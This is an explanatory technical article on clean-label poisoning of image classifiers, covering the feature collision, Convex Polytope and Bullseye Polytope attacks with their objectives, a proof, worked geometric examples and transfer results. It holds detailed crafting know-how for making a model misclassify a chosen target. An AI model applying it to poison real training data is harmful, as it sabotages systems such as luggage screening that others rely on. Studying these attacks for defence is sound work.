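# Clean-label data poisoning with polytope attacks: how it works, how far it scales, and what defends against it

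## What is a clean-label poisoning attack, and what must the attacker know?

A clean-label poisoning attack makes an image classifier misclassify one chosen picture by slightly altering a few of its training pictures, which keep their correct labels. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that recurs throughout the literature. It started with neural networks that could already sort CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, and trained each network further on 500 new images, 50 per class. The attackers had altered the pixels of five of the 50 ships, intending the changes to be small enough that a person checking the set would still call them ships. After this training, the network classified one photograph of a frog as a ship, although the photograph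 was unaltered and was not among the 500. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) used the same five ships against 50 different frogs, one at a time, and a shortened run of its own attack succeeded in 42.5% of attempts.

The frog photograph is the *target*, the unaltered test image that the attacker wants misclassified. Each altered ship is a *poison*, made from an original photograph called its *base image*. "Ship" is the *poison class*, which is both the true class of the poisons and the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. The *success rate* is usually the share of attempts after which the model assigns the target to the poison class, so a frog classified as a truck counts as a failure.

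One of two limits that keep the attack inconspicuous is the *perturbation budget*, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. In the ship and frog experiments it was a generous 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), an independent comparison of several attacks, reproduced the method at this setting and obtained a visibly noisy image of an aeroplane. The paper's own benchmark allows a change of 8 steps.

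The other limit is the number of poisons. Papers usually report it as the *poison fraction*, here 5 out of 500, or 1%. The fraction is a poor measure without the count. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the fraction at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed considerably and in no consistent direction.

### How the victim trains

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The *feature extractor*, written φ, turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers (2,048 in InceptionV3, a widely used network). The space of all such vectors is the *feature space*. The *linear classifier*, the network's last layer, has a list of weights $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each class $c$. It computes the score $w_c \cdot \phi(x) + b_c$ for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Because the scores are linear, the boundary between any two classes in feature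 space is flat, like a straight line across a sheet of paper. Training the classifier shifts and tilts these boundaries until the training images fall on the correct sides.

The victim is whoever trains on the poisoned data, and may train part of the network or all of it. In *linear transfer learning*, the victim freezes an extractor pretrained on a large collection of images and fits only a new linear classifier to the new images. In *end-to-end transfer learning*, the victim starts from the same pretrained extractor but retrains it together with the classifier. *Training from scratch* starts from random weights, so the poisoned data help shape the whole network. Transfer learning is common because labelled images are often scarce, and a few thousand are enough to fit a last layer but too few to train a good network from scratch.

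It matters to the attacker whether the victim retrains the feature extractor, because retraining changes the feature vectors of the poisons and the target, which stay fixed if the extractor is frozen. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018), which gave clean-label attacks their name, showed this difference with a single poison. With a frozen extractor, the decision boundary tilted to include the poison in its labeled class, which put the target in that class too. When every layer could change, the early layers adjusted until the poison's vector was back among those of other images in its class, and the boundary hardly moved.

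Some early tests of "transfer learning" also made the attack easier than it would be in real transfer learning. Shafahi and colleagues pretrained and retrained on the same CIFAR-10 images in their end-to-end tests. Zhu and colleagues used different images for the two stages but drew both sets from CIFAR-10, so the extractor had already learned to separate frogs from ships. Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, which is closer to what a real user would do.

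### What the attacker knows and controls

Before making the poisons, the attacker must know in detail what the target image will look like. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target photograph left to right after the poisons were ready, the success rate of one early attack fell from 92% to 7%.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim's model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights, which is plausible because many victims build on published networks whose weights anyone can download. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker knows only the network's design, or architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows neither the weights nor the architecture. Usage varies somewhat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reserves "white-box" for an attacker who also knows the training data, while Shafahi and colleagues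 gave their attacker the weights but not the data. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grant the attacker nearly everything, arguing that a defender should plan for the worst case.

An attacker without the victim's weights trains *substitute models* and crafts the poisons on those. Poisons tuned to one network's feature space may do nothing in another's, so attackers usually tune them to many networks at once and hope they will also work on the victim. Aghakhani and colleagues used 18 substitutes: six architectures, each trained with three settings of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. They then attacked eight victims. Six shared an architecture with the substitutes but had different weights (a grey-box test), and the other two had architectures that the attacker had not used.

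Even the black-box attacker in these experiments knows a lot. By default, Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the attacker has the images used to pretrain the victim's extractor, though not the 500 used for the later training. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, note that most poisoning described as black-box relies on substitutes in this way, and therefore requires some knowledge of the victim's data or model. Querying the victim's model with trial images, a standard black-box method against finished models, helps little here because the model the attacker wants to fool does not exist until the victim has trained on the poisons.

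An attacker who leaves pictures on the web for a data collector to find adds images to the training set. Most experiments on targeted attacks instead replace clean images with altered versions of themselves. The five poisoned ships, for example, were made from five of the 50 ships already in the 500-image set, which left the victim with 45 clean ships. Shafahi and colleagues' test with a frozen extractor is an exception, since it added one poison to 1,800 clean images. Xu and colleagues call replacing "notably easier" because it removes clean data and slightly raises the poison fraction.

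The measurement they cite for this shows that replacing clean images with poisons has only a small advantage over adding poisons. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ran the same attack both ways on handwritten digits, with poisons equal to 3% of the clean data. Across three types of model, replacing lowered accuracy by 23.10, 6.35 and 9.62 points, and adding lowered it by 22.97, 6.10 and 9.55. However, their attack targeted overall accuracy and they discarded clean images at random, so the gap could be wider with one target and only 50 clean images in the poison class. The larger doubt is whether replacement is practical since, as they point out, an attacker with no access to the victim's systems is less likely to be able to replace anything.

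### How it differs from other attacks

The best-known way to fool an image classifier is the *adversarial example*, in which the attacker alters the test image without changing the model. The attacker must therefore control the image before the model classifies it. Shafahi and colleagues describe a retailer who wants a competitor's emails marked as spam. The retailer cannot edit those emails, but can poison the spam filter by sending messages that end up in its training data. Poisoning is harder than making an adversarial example because the attacker has to shift the decision boundary of a model the victim has not yet trained, rather than move an input across a fixed boundary.

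An attacker who controls the labels can use a much simpler method, *label flipping*. They only need to put the frog photograph itself into the training set under the label "ship" and let the network memorise it. The clean-label restriction, which rules this out, is realistic because many training sets get their labels from human reviewers or some other outside process that would catch the mislabelled frog.

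A *backdoor attack* trains a model to misclassify any test image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch that the attacker has added to the corner of some training images. The attacker does not need to choose the test image in advance, but must add the trigger to it, and so must be able to alter both training and test data. Some backdoor attacks are also clean-label, because the term means only that every label is correct, whatever the attack's goal.

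Indiscriminate attacks, also called availability attacks, aim to lower a model's overall accuracy, so testing the model tends to reveal them. A targeted attack is harder to detect this way because it barely changes overall accuracy. When Shafahi and colleagues poisoned a classifier of dogs and fish 1,099 times, each time with a different target, every attempt succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary test images (*clean accuracy*) fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 points and never by more than 0.4. In Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments, increasing the number of poisons from three to ten raised the success rate from 28% to 58%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.6%.

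Misclassifying one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and the poisons are unlikely to cause many other errors because they are few and correctly labelled. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) illustrates how testing can therefore miss the attack, using the example of a security system that classifies luggage. Its operators test it on new images, find nothing wrong and deploy it. The system works normally until it classifies the attacker's own bag as safe.

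### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

The attacker picks the changes to the poisons, the victim trains on the result, and only then does the target get its label. Geiping and colleagues write this as one minimisation inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t;\theta^*(\delta)),\,y_p\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

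Here $F$ is the network and $\theta$ its weights. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ shrinks as the network assigns more probability to the stated label. The change $\delta_i$ to training image $x_i$ is zero unless that image is a poison, and it may not alter any pixel of a poison by more than ε. In the inner problem, on the right, the victim looks for weights $\theta^*$ that give all $N$ training images their correct labels $y_i$. In the outer problem, on the left, the attacker chooses $\delta$ so that those same weights give the target $x_t$ the poison class $y_p$.

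$\delta$ affects the attacker's loss only through $\theta^*$, the weights that training produces. To learn whether a pixel should be lighter or darker, the attacker has to work out how changing it would alter those weights. This is difficult, but feasible for simple models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach to early attacks on models such as support vector machines, whose training problem has an exact solution that the attacker can differentiate.

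A deep network has no such solution. Training sets its weights through a long series of small corrections, each dependent on the one before, and the attacker would have to trace every pixel's influence through all of them. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of corrections at around 100,000 in its setting, and numerical errors build up along the way. The victim also draws the initial weights and the order of the images at random, so the attacker cannot know which training run to trace. Huang and colleagues found that poisons tuned to a single network at a single stage of training failed to steer freshly initialised networks. Their method looks only two corrections ahead and averages over 24 partly trained networks. *Witches' Brew* uses gradient matching, which avoids looking ahead by crafting poisons that push training in the direction that misclassifies the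 target.

Freezing the extractor removes most of the difficulty. The victim's training then changes only the linear classifier's boundaries, not the vectors of the target or the poisons. An attacker who has the extractor, or good substitutes for it, can compute those vectors beforehand and adjust the poisons' pixels until their vectors lie where the attacker wants them, without simulating any training. The nested problem becomes a geometric one of where to place the poisons' vectors, relative to the target's, so that a linear classifier that labels the poisons correctly will get the target wrong. Feature collision places them on top of the target's vector, and Convex Polytope places them around it. Both rely on the victim fitting the training data closely enough to put the poisons on the "ship" side of the boundary.

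## Why does surrounding an image with correctly labelled ones change its predicted label?

If a linear classifier gives several points the same label, it must also give that label to every point inside the convex polytope they form. Zhu and colleagues based the Convex Polytope attack (CP) on this fact. They altered five ship images until the frog image's feature vector lay inside the polytope formed by theirs. They wanted to overcome two weaknesses of a simpler attack, feature collision.

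### Feature collision

To make a poison $x_p$ from a base image $x_b$, Shafahi and colleagues solve

$$x_p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|\phi(x)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target $x_t$ in feature space. The second is the squared distance between the poison's pixels and the base image's, weighted by the constant β. The algorithm alternates between changing the pixels to bring the poison's feature vector closer to the target's and moving them part of the way back towards the base image. The result can look like a ship but have nearly the same feature vector as a frog, because small changes to the pixels can add up to a large change in a network's output.

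When the victim trains on this image, the classifier learns to put it on the "ship" side of the boundary. The poison's distance from that boundary is its *margin*. If the target is closer to the poison than the margin, the target must be on the ship side too.

In Shafahi and colleagues' test on dogs and fish, one such poison always succeeded, and the victim misclassified the targets with a median confidence of 99.6%. An older method, which estimates how much each training image influences a prediction, had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Adding the poison rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% success elsewhere, because their classifier had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, whatever the poison looked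 like.

The penalty on pixel changes discourages large alterations but doesn't forbid them. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), a paper on defences, judges the penalty too weak to guarantee clean-label poisons and prefers a hard limit on how much each pixel can change. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the penalty version on CIFAR-10, it made an image of a cat unrecognisable. The attack can still work under a hard limit. Shafahi and colleagues reached 100% success on dogs and fish when they allowed each pixel to change by only 2 of 255 brightness steps, although they used large photographs and a known extractor.

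Zhu and colleagues attribute the visible damage to the collision objective, which requires the poison to match the target on all of the hundreds or thousands of entries in a feature vector. To achieve this, the optimiser often adds recognisable parts of the target to the poison. When the researchers altered photographs of hooks to make a network misclassify a fish, one hook acquired a fish's tail and another almost a whole fish, which a human labeller would notice.

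The other weakness is that feature collision tends to fail on an extractor the attacker does not have, where the two vectors may no longer coincide. *SAGE* (2026), which tests a way of cleaning poisoned training data, still includes feature collision among its attacks but gives the attacker the victim's pretrained extractor. The obvious remedy is to make $k$ poisons collide with the target in $m$ substitute models at once, by minimising

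$$L_{FC}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})-\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

where $\phi^{(i)}$ is the extractor of substitute $i$ and $x_p^{(j)}$ is poison $j$. Dividing by the squared length of the target's vector stops a network with large feature values from dominating the sum. But every added network brings another full set of conditions, and so makes traces of the target more likely.

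### The guarantee behind Convex Polytope

Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for a weaker condition that would still give the target the wrong label. The *convex hull* of the poisons is the set of all weighted averages of their feature vectors, with weights that are non-negative and add up to one. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is usually a filled triangle. Their Proposition 1 states that two conditions are equivalent:

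1. Every linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" also labels the target "ship".
2. The target's feature vector lies in the convex hull of the poisons' feature vectors.

For the proof, write $t$ for the target's vector and $z_1,\dots,z_k$ for the poisons'. Suppose first that the target is in the hull, so that $t=\sum_j c_j z_j$ for some suitable weights $c_j$. Take any classifier that labels all the poisons "ship", and any rival class $r$. The lead of "ship" over $r$ at a point $z$ is

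$$d_r(z)=(w_{\text{ship}}-w_r)\cdot z+(b_{\text{ship}}-b_r)$$

This lead is positive at every poison. Because the weights $c_j$ add up to one, the lead at the target is the same weighted average of the leads at the poisons, $d_r(t)=\sum_j c_j\,d_r(z_j)$. An average of positive numbers is positive, so "ship" scores higher than $r$ at the target. The same holds for every rival class, so the classifier labels the target "ship".

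For the converse, suppose the target is outside the hull. It is enough to find one linear classifier that labels all the poisons "ship" and the target something else. Let $u$ be the point of the hull nearest to $t$, let $v=u-t$, and define

$$f(z)=v\cdot(z-u)$$

At the target, $f(t)=-\|v\|^2$, which is negative. At every poison $z_j$, $f(z_j)\ge 0$, because moving a small fraction η of the way from $u$ to $z_j$ cannot reduce the distance to the target. The path stays inside the hull, and $u$ is the hull's nearest point to the target. Half the squared distance along the path is $\tfrac12\|u+\eta(z_j-u)-t\|^2$, so its derivative at $\eta=0$, which is $v\cdot(z_j-u)=f(z_j)$, cannot be negative.

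Placing the boundary halfway, at $f=-\tfrac12\|v\|^2$, puts all the poisons on one side, which the classifier labels "ship", and the target on the other. The boundary can't stay at $f=0$, where Zhu and colleagues' printed proof leaves it, because at least one poison always lies exactly there. Moving it corrects the proof, and the proposition still holds.

The hull of a single poison is a point, so the guarantee would require that poison to coincide exactly with the target in feature space. Several poisons can be well away from the target as long as they surround it. The proposition covers every possible linear classifier, but the victim trains only one, so a target outside the hull may still be labelled "ship", depending on where that classifier's boundary falls.

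### How the attack makes its poisons

Convex Polytope searches for poisons whose hull contains the target, or comes close to it, in the feature space of every substitute. Write $t^{(i)}$ for the target's vector in substitute $i$, and $z_j^{(i)}$ for the vector of poison $j$ there. The attacker then solves

$$\min_{\text{poisons},\ \text{coefficients}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|t^{(i)}-\sum_{j}c_j^{(i)}z_j^{(i)}\big\|^2}{\|t^{(i)}\|^2}$$

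$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{j}c_j^{(i)}=1,\quad c_j^{(i)}\ge 0,\quad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The last condition applies the perturbation budget to every pixel. The substitute networks share the same poisons, but each has its own coefficients $c^{(i)}$, so the target can lie near one corner of the hull in one network and near a different corner in another.

Zhu and colleagues describe their collision loss as the special case in which every coefficient is $1/k$. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong, and a little algebra confirms it. In one network, if $\bar z$ is the mean of the poisons' vectors,

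$$\sum_{j}\|z_j-t\|^2=k\,\|\bar z-t\|^2+\sum_{j}\|z_j-\bar z\|^2$$

The left side is the collision loss, apart from the scaling. The right side splits it into the distance from the poisons' mean to the target and the spread of the poisons around that mean. Bullseye Polytope sets the coefficients to $1/k$, so it minimises only the distance. Feature collision also minimises the spread, so it has to move all the poisons onto the target.

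Optimising the coefficients and the images together is difficult, so the algorithm alternates between them. It begins with unaltered base images and equal coefficients, then repeats three steps:

1. **Fit the coefficients.** For each substitute, hold the images fixed and find the weighted average of the poisons' vectors that comes closest to the target. The algorithm does this with small gradient steps, after each of which it moves the coefficients back to the nearest set that is non-negative and sums to one.
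2. **Adjust the images.** Hold the coefficients fixed and take one gradient step on the pixels of all the poisons.
3. **Clip.** Bring any pixel that has moved more than ε from its base image back to the limit.

Zhu and colleagues ran up to 4,000 rounds, updating the images only once per round because each update requires backpropagation through every substitute network. They expected fitting five coefficients to take little time by comparison, but Aghakhani and colleagues later found that it took most of the running time.

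### A worked example

Suppose the feature space has only two dimensions. The target is at (5, 5), and the three poisons are at (5.1, 7), (5.1, 3) and (2, 5). The poisons form a triangle with the target inside.

The first two poisons are equally far above and below the target, so their coefficients must be equal. Call each of them $a$, which leaves $1-2a$ for the third. Matching the horizontal coordinate gives

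$$5.1\cdot 2a+2\,(1-2a)=5$$

so $a=3/6.2\approx 0.484$, and the third coefficient is about 0.032. The vertical coordinate then matches as well, since $7a+3a+5(1-2a)=5$. The weighted average lands exactly on the target and the CP loss is zero. The collision loss for the same points, before scaling, is $4.01+4.01+9=17.02$, and feature collision would go on pulling all three poisons inwards.

The proposition now guarantees the target's label, but the target is only 0.1 from the triangle's right-hand edge, the vertical line at 5.1. The other two edges are about 1.63 away. At zero loss the gradient is also zero, so CP stops moving the poisons. If the target were slightly further right relative to the poisons in the victim's feature space, it would be outside the hull.

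### What can break the guarantee

The proposition applies only if the victim's classifier labels the poisons themselves "ship", and it doesn't always do so, even though they have that label in the training set. Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made their victims fit all 500 images closely, but Aghakhani and colleagues found that victims labelled only 85.2% of CP's poisons "ship" when the attack used ten of them. The clean frogs in the training set are one cause. If some of them lie close to the target in the victim's feature space, the classifier tends to keep the target on the frog side of its boundary, often along with a few of the nearby poisons.

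The effect of losing a poison depends on its coefficient. In the example, if the classifier mislabels the poison at (2, 5), the edge between the other two still passes 0.1 from the target. If it mislabels the one at (5.1, 7), the nearest point of the remaining hull is 1.63 from the target.

Ordinary training practice also weakens both attacks. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reran them in close to their original settings, with the attacker knowing the network, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and CP 88%. They then trained the victims with stochastic gradient descent, the usual algorithm for image networks, instead of the original papers' Adam, and added random flips and crops of the training images. The success rates fell to 51% and 19%. Flipping or cropping a poison changes its feature vector, so the victim often trains on points other than those the attacker arranged.

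The hull must also carry over to the victim's feature space. The hull of five points has at most four dimensions, while the feature space has hundreds or thousands, so a target that lies in the hull in 18 substitute networks will almost certainly be slightly outside it in a nineteenth. Against an unknown extractor, the attack therefore depends on the target being near the hull rather than in it.

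For this case, Zhu and colleagues suppose that the victim's classifier places every poison at least a distance ρ inside the ship region. By the same averaging as in the first half of the proof, every point of the hull is then also at least ρ inside, so any target within ρ of the hull gets the label "ship". Feature collision has the same tolerance, but the target has to lie within ρ of one of the poisons.

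In the worked example, suppose ρ is 0.5 and the victim's network places the target at (5.3, 5) but leaves the poisons unmoved. The target is outside the triangle but only 0.2 from its edge, so the attack still succeeds. The nearest poison is 2.01 away, much too far to guarantee the label by itself. The region within 0.5 of the triangle has an area of about 12.7, compared with a total of 2.4 for the three discs of that radius around the poisons. This comparison favours CP somewhat because it uses the same poisons for both attacks, whereas feature collision would have placed its poisons much nearer the target, where a small disc might be enough. The argument makes better transfer plausible, but the size of the gain has to be measured by experiment.

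### Dropout, and the comparison with feature collision

A hull that surrounds the target in every substitute network is more likely to surround it, or nearly surround it, in the victim when the substitutes are more varied. Memory limits how many networks an attacker can use at once, so Zhu and colleagues add variety by leaving dropout on while they craft the poisons. In every round, dropout switches off each neuron in the substitutes with probability $p$ (between 0.2 and 0.3 in their experiments) and multiplies the outputs of the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average signal the same. This gives a slightly different set of networks each time without using more memory. In loss curves for one frog image, dropout lowered the loss that feature collision could reach on the victim, and lowered CP's considerably more.

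Their main experiment compared CP with the multi-network version of feature collision, using the frozen extractors, 18 substitutes and eight victim architectures that Aghakhani and colleagues later adopted. Feature collision succeeded in at most half of its attempts against each victim, while CP succeeded in nearly half or more than half against most of them. Aghakhani and colleagues reported that CP's average advantage was 20%.

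In that experiment the attacker had trained the substitutes on the same images as the victim's extractor. Zhu and colleagues also tried using only 12 substitutes, trained on entirely different CIFAR-10 images from the victim's. CP still worked against some victims, and it worked better against large networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than against small ones such as MobileNetV2. They suggest this is because large networks fit their training data, including the poisons, more closely.

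Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the two attacks had not been compared on equal terms, because CP had a hard limit on pixel changes, while feature collision used the original penalty. Their benchmark lets both attacks change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. Its second dataset, TinyImageNet, has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Success rate over 100 trials, known extractor | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
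|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | 22% | 33% |
| TinyImageNet, 250 poisons | 49% | 14% |

The 11-point difference on CIFAR-10 could be partly chance, but the 35-point difference on TinyImageNet, where the older attack, feature collision, did better, is too large for that. CP's objective may explain why it did worse there. The gradient that moves a poison is proportional to the poison's coefficient, so once a few poisons surround the target, CP can leave the others almost unchanged, whereas feature collision pulls all 250 towards the target.

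On extractors the attacker had not seen, both attacks succeeded 7% of the time on CIFAR-10, and 2% and 1% of the time on TinyImageNet. However, the attacker in this benchmark crafts poisons on only one network, while CP's claim to better transfer rests on using many. The benchmark shows that surrounding the target is not always better than colliding with it, but it does not overturn the result from 18 substitute networks.

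### When the victim retrains every layer

Everything so far assumes a frozen extractor, since retraining it can separate the poisons from the target again. To counter this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target, called a *watermark*, into each base image before the optimisation, so that some of the target's features survive retraining. With 50 poisons made from different base images and a watermark of 30% opacity, they got a network to label birds as dogs in about 60% of attempts. Retraining barely moved the decision boundary and instead pulled the bird's feature vector into the dog class along with the poisons.

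Zhu and colleagues used no watermark and only five poisons. CP almost never succeeded when applied only to the final feature vector. It failed every time on ResNet50, even though the substitutes included that architecture, and did best on ResNet18, which they did not include. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to capacity, arguing that a larger network is better at learning what distinguishes a frog from an altered ship, and so classifies the frog correctly despite the poisons.

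Their solution was to surround the target at several depths of the network. They cut each substitute into $n$ blocks and added up the CP loss at the end of each block:

$$\min\ \sum_{l=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x_t)-\sum_{j}c_{l,j}^{(i)}\,\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x_p^{(j)})\big\|^2}{\|\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}(x_t)\|^2}$$

Here $\phi_{1:l}^{(i)}$ is the part of substitute $i$ up to the end of block $l$, and every block has its own coefficients. The limits on the coefficients and pixels stay the same. Zhu and colleagues say this should help because features from the early blocks separate the classes less well, which makes it easier to detach the target from its own class, and because each shortened network acts as an additional, simpler substitute.

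With 12 substitutes from four architectures, the success rate rose above 60% against every victim that shared an architecture with any of them. GoogLeNet, which differs most from the substitutes in design, remained very hard to attack.

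## How does Bullseye Polytope craft its images, and what does centring the target gain?

Bullseye Polytope (BP) adjusts the poison images until the average of their feature vectors matches the target's vector. This puts the target at the centre of the polytope, whereas Convex Polytope (CP) tends to leave it near an edge. Aghakhani and colleagues expected a centred target to be more likely to stay inside the polytope when the victim's feature space differs from the substitutes'. The change also makes the attack simpler and much faster.

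### Why Convex Polytope leaves the target near an edge

CP stops moving the poisons once the target is inside the hull, because its loss is then zero however deep the target is. The target therefore tends to end up just inside the face it crossed.

How CP fits its coefficients adds to the problem. The coefficients start out equal, but Aghakhani and colleagues observed that they become uneven almost immediately, because each fit gives more weight to the poisons already closest to the target. The next update then moves those poisons the most.

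A small coefficient means the target is close to a face. Suppose the target is the weighted average $t=\sum_j c_j z_j$, and let $h_j$ be the distance from poison $j$ to the flat face through all the other poisons. The target's distance from that face is then $c_j h_j$, because distance from the face is a linear function of position, equal to $h_j$ at poison $j$ and zero at every other poison. In the triangle from the previous section, the poison at (2, 5) had a coefficient of about 0.032 and was 3.1 from the opposite edge, so the target was 0.1 from that edge.

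### The Bullseye Polytope objective

BP fixes every coefficient at $1/k$ and changes only the images:

$$\min_{\text{poisons}}\ \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|t^{(i)}-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}z_j^{(i)}\big\|^2}{\|t^{(i)}\|^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x_p^{(j)}-x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker adjusts and clips the images as in CP but skips fitting the coefficients, which took about 15 of CP's 17 hours. If the victim is going to retrain the feature extractor, the attacker applies the same loss at several depths of each network, as in CP.

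Any set of poisons with zero BP loss also has zero CP loss, because CP also allows equal coefficients. But CP's optimiser may never find such a set, since CP loss is just as low whenever the target is anywhere inside the hull.

Feature collision and BP have different gradients. Feature collision pulls each poison's vector $z_j$ directly towards the target $t$, in the direction $t-z_j$, whereas BP pulls every poison's vector in the same direction, $t-\bar z$, where $\bar z$ is the mean of those vectors. Zhu and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe feature collision as CP with equal coefficients, because that describes BP.

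In the earlier triangle, the poisons are at (5.1, 7), (5.1, 3) and (2, 5), and the target is at (5, 5). CP would leave the triangle unchanged, and feature collision would shrink it to a single point at the target. The poisons' mean is about (4.07, 5), so BP would slide the whole triangle 0.93 to the right without changing its shape, leaving the target 1.03 from the nearest edge. Real poisons cannot move this freely, because the attacker controls only their pixels and can change each one by at most ε.

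### A centred triangle

Now suppose the poisons are at (6.5, 7), (6.5, 3) and (2, 5). Their coordinates add to (15, 15), so their mean is at the target, (5, 5). The target is 1.5 from the right-hand edge and about 1.22 from each of the other two, compared with 0.1 from the nearest edge of the off-centre triangle.

Suppose the victim's network places the target 0.2 further to the right, at (5.2, 5), and leaves the poisons where they were. The target is now outside the off-centre triangle, which ends at 5.1, but it is still inside the centred triangle, about 1.3 from every edge.

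The shift has moved the target slightly deeper, because the mean of a triangle's corners is usually not the point furthest from its edges. Aghakhani and colleagues use "centre" to mean the poisons' centre of mass, which is easy to compute and guarantees a reasonable depth if the polytope is wide in every direction, but does not maximise the depth.

The centred triangle has a collision loss of $6.25+6.25+9=21.5$ before scaling, which is higher than the off-centre triangle's 17.02. The centred triangle is therefore worse under feature collision's objective, even though it better tolerates a change of network.

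### Does the gain come from centring?

Unlike CP, BP weights the poisons equally and does not search for coefficients. In slides for a conference talk, Aghakhani and colleagues ask whether BP's better results come from centring the target or just from easier optimisation. They tested this by running BP with nine other sets of fixed coefficients. None of the ten versions searches for coefficients, so dropping the search cannot explain any difference between their results.

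They ranked the sets by entropy, which measures how evenly the weight is spread:

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\log_2 c_j$$

With five poisons, entropy is highest when the coefficients are equal, at $\log_2 5$, or about 2.32 bits. In the most uneven set, one poison had a coefficient of 0.9 and the other four had 0.025 each, for an entropy of 0.67 bits. In the most even of the nine alternatives, the coefficients ranged from 0.17 to 0.23, for an entropy of 2.31 bits.

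Coefficient sets with higher entropy, meaning more evenly divided weight, generally had higher success rates, especially against victims whose architectures were not among the substitutes. CP's coefficients settled at an average entropy of about 1.70 bits, equivalent to dividing the weight equally among 3.2 of the five poisons. The gain therefore comes partly from dividing the weight more evenly, not only from dropping the search for coefficients.

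It is less certain that distance from the edge is the reason, because entropy is only a rough guide to that distance. One set of coefficients, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, had an entropy of 1.72 bits, but the zero puts the target on a face of the polytope. Another set had almost the same entropy, 1.77 bits, but keeps the target inside by giving one poison 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each.

Uneven coefficients also make the attack depend on fewer poisons. If one poison has a coefficient of 0.9, it has to be nine times closer to the target than the average of the other four is. The attack is then nearly a feature collision with a single image, and it could fail for the same reasons, regardless of where the polytope's edges are.

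### Multi-draw dropout

Like CP, BP leaves dropout on while crafting the poisons, so a substitute network produces a slightly different vector for the same poison each time. This noise causes more trouble for BP because CP can refit its coefficients to the new vectors, and many arrangements of the poisons give it a low loss. BP's loss is low only when the mean lands on one point, and the pixels that achieve this change with every dropout pattern. Aghakhani and colleagues found that BP's loss fluctuated much more than CP's and that gradient descent had more difficulty converging.

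Bullseye Polytope addresses this with *multi-draw dropout*. In each round, the attacker passes every poison through every substitute $R$ times, with different neurons switched off each time, and averages the resulting vectors before computing the loss. BP-3x and BP-5x use $R=3$ and $R=5$.

A short calculation shows why this helps. Let μ be the poisons' mean vector averaged over all dropout patterns, let $V$ be the variance of a single draw around μ, and treat the target's vector as fixed. With $R$ independent draws, the expected squared distance is

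$$\mathbb{E}\,\|t-\bar z_R\|^2=\|t-\mu\|^2+\frac{V}{R}$$

The first term measures how far off-centre the target is, and the second is noise. Three draws cut the noise to a third.

When victims retrained the whole network, using three draws instead of one raised BP's success rate by 8.5 points. Further draws added little. With a frozen extractor, going from three draws to five raised the success rate, averaged over the course of the attack, by less than one point and increased crafting time from 88 to 141 minutes. CP gained nothing from extra draws, perhaps because refitting its coefficients already absorbs much of the noise.

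### Attacking an object from several angles

A poisoner who prepares for one photograph may find that the victim's camera takes a different one, and even mirroring the target can defeat an attack. BP's *multi-target mode* prepares for this by using several photographs of the same object. It replaces the target's vector in the objective with the mean over $N$ views:

$$\bar t^{(i)}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\phi^{(i)}\big(x_t^{(n)}\big)$$

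Aghakhani and colleagues tested this on the Multi-View Car dataset, which contains photographs of 20 cars taken every three to four degrees through a full rotation. They shrank the photographs to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels so that their existing networks could classify them. Those networks most often misclassified cars as ships, so the researchers chose "frog" as the poison class to avoid counting such mistakes as successful attacks. They attacked only the 14 cars that the networks already classified correctly more than 90% of the time.

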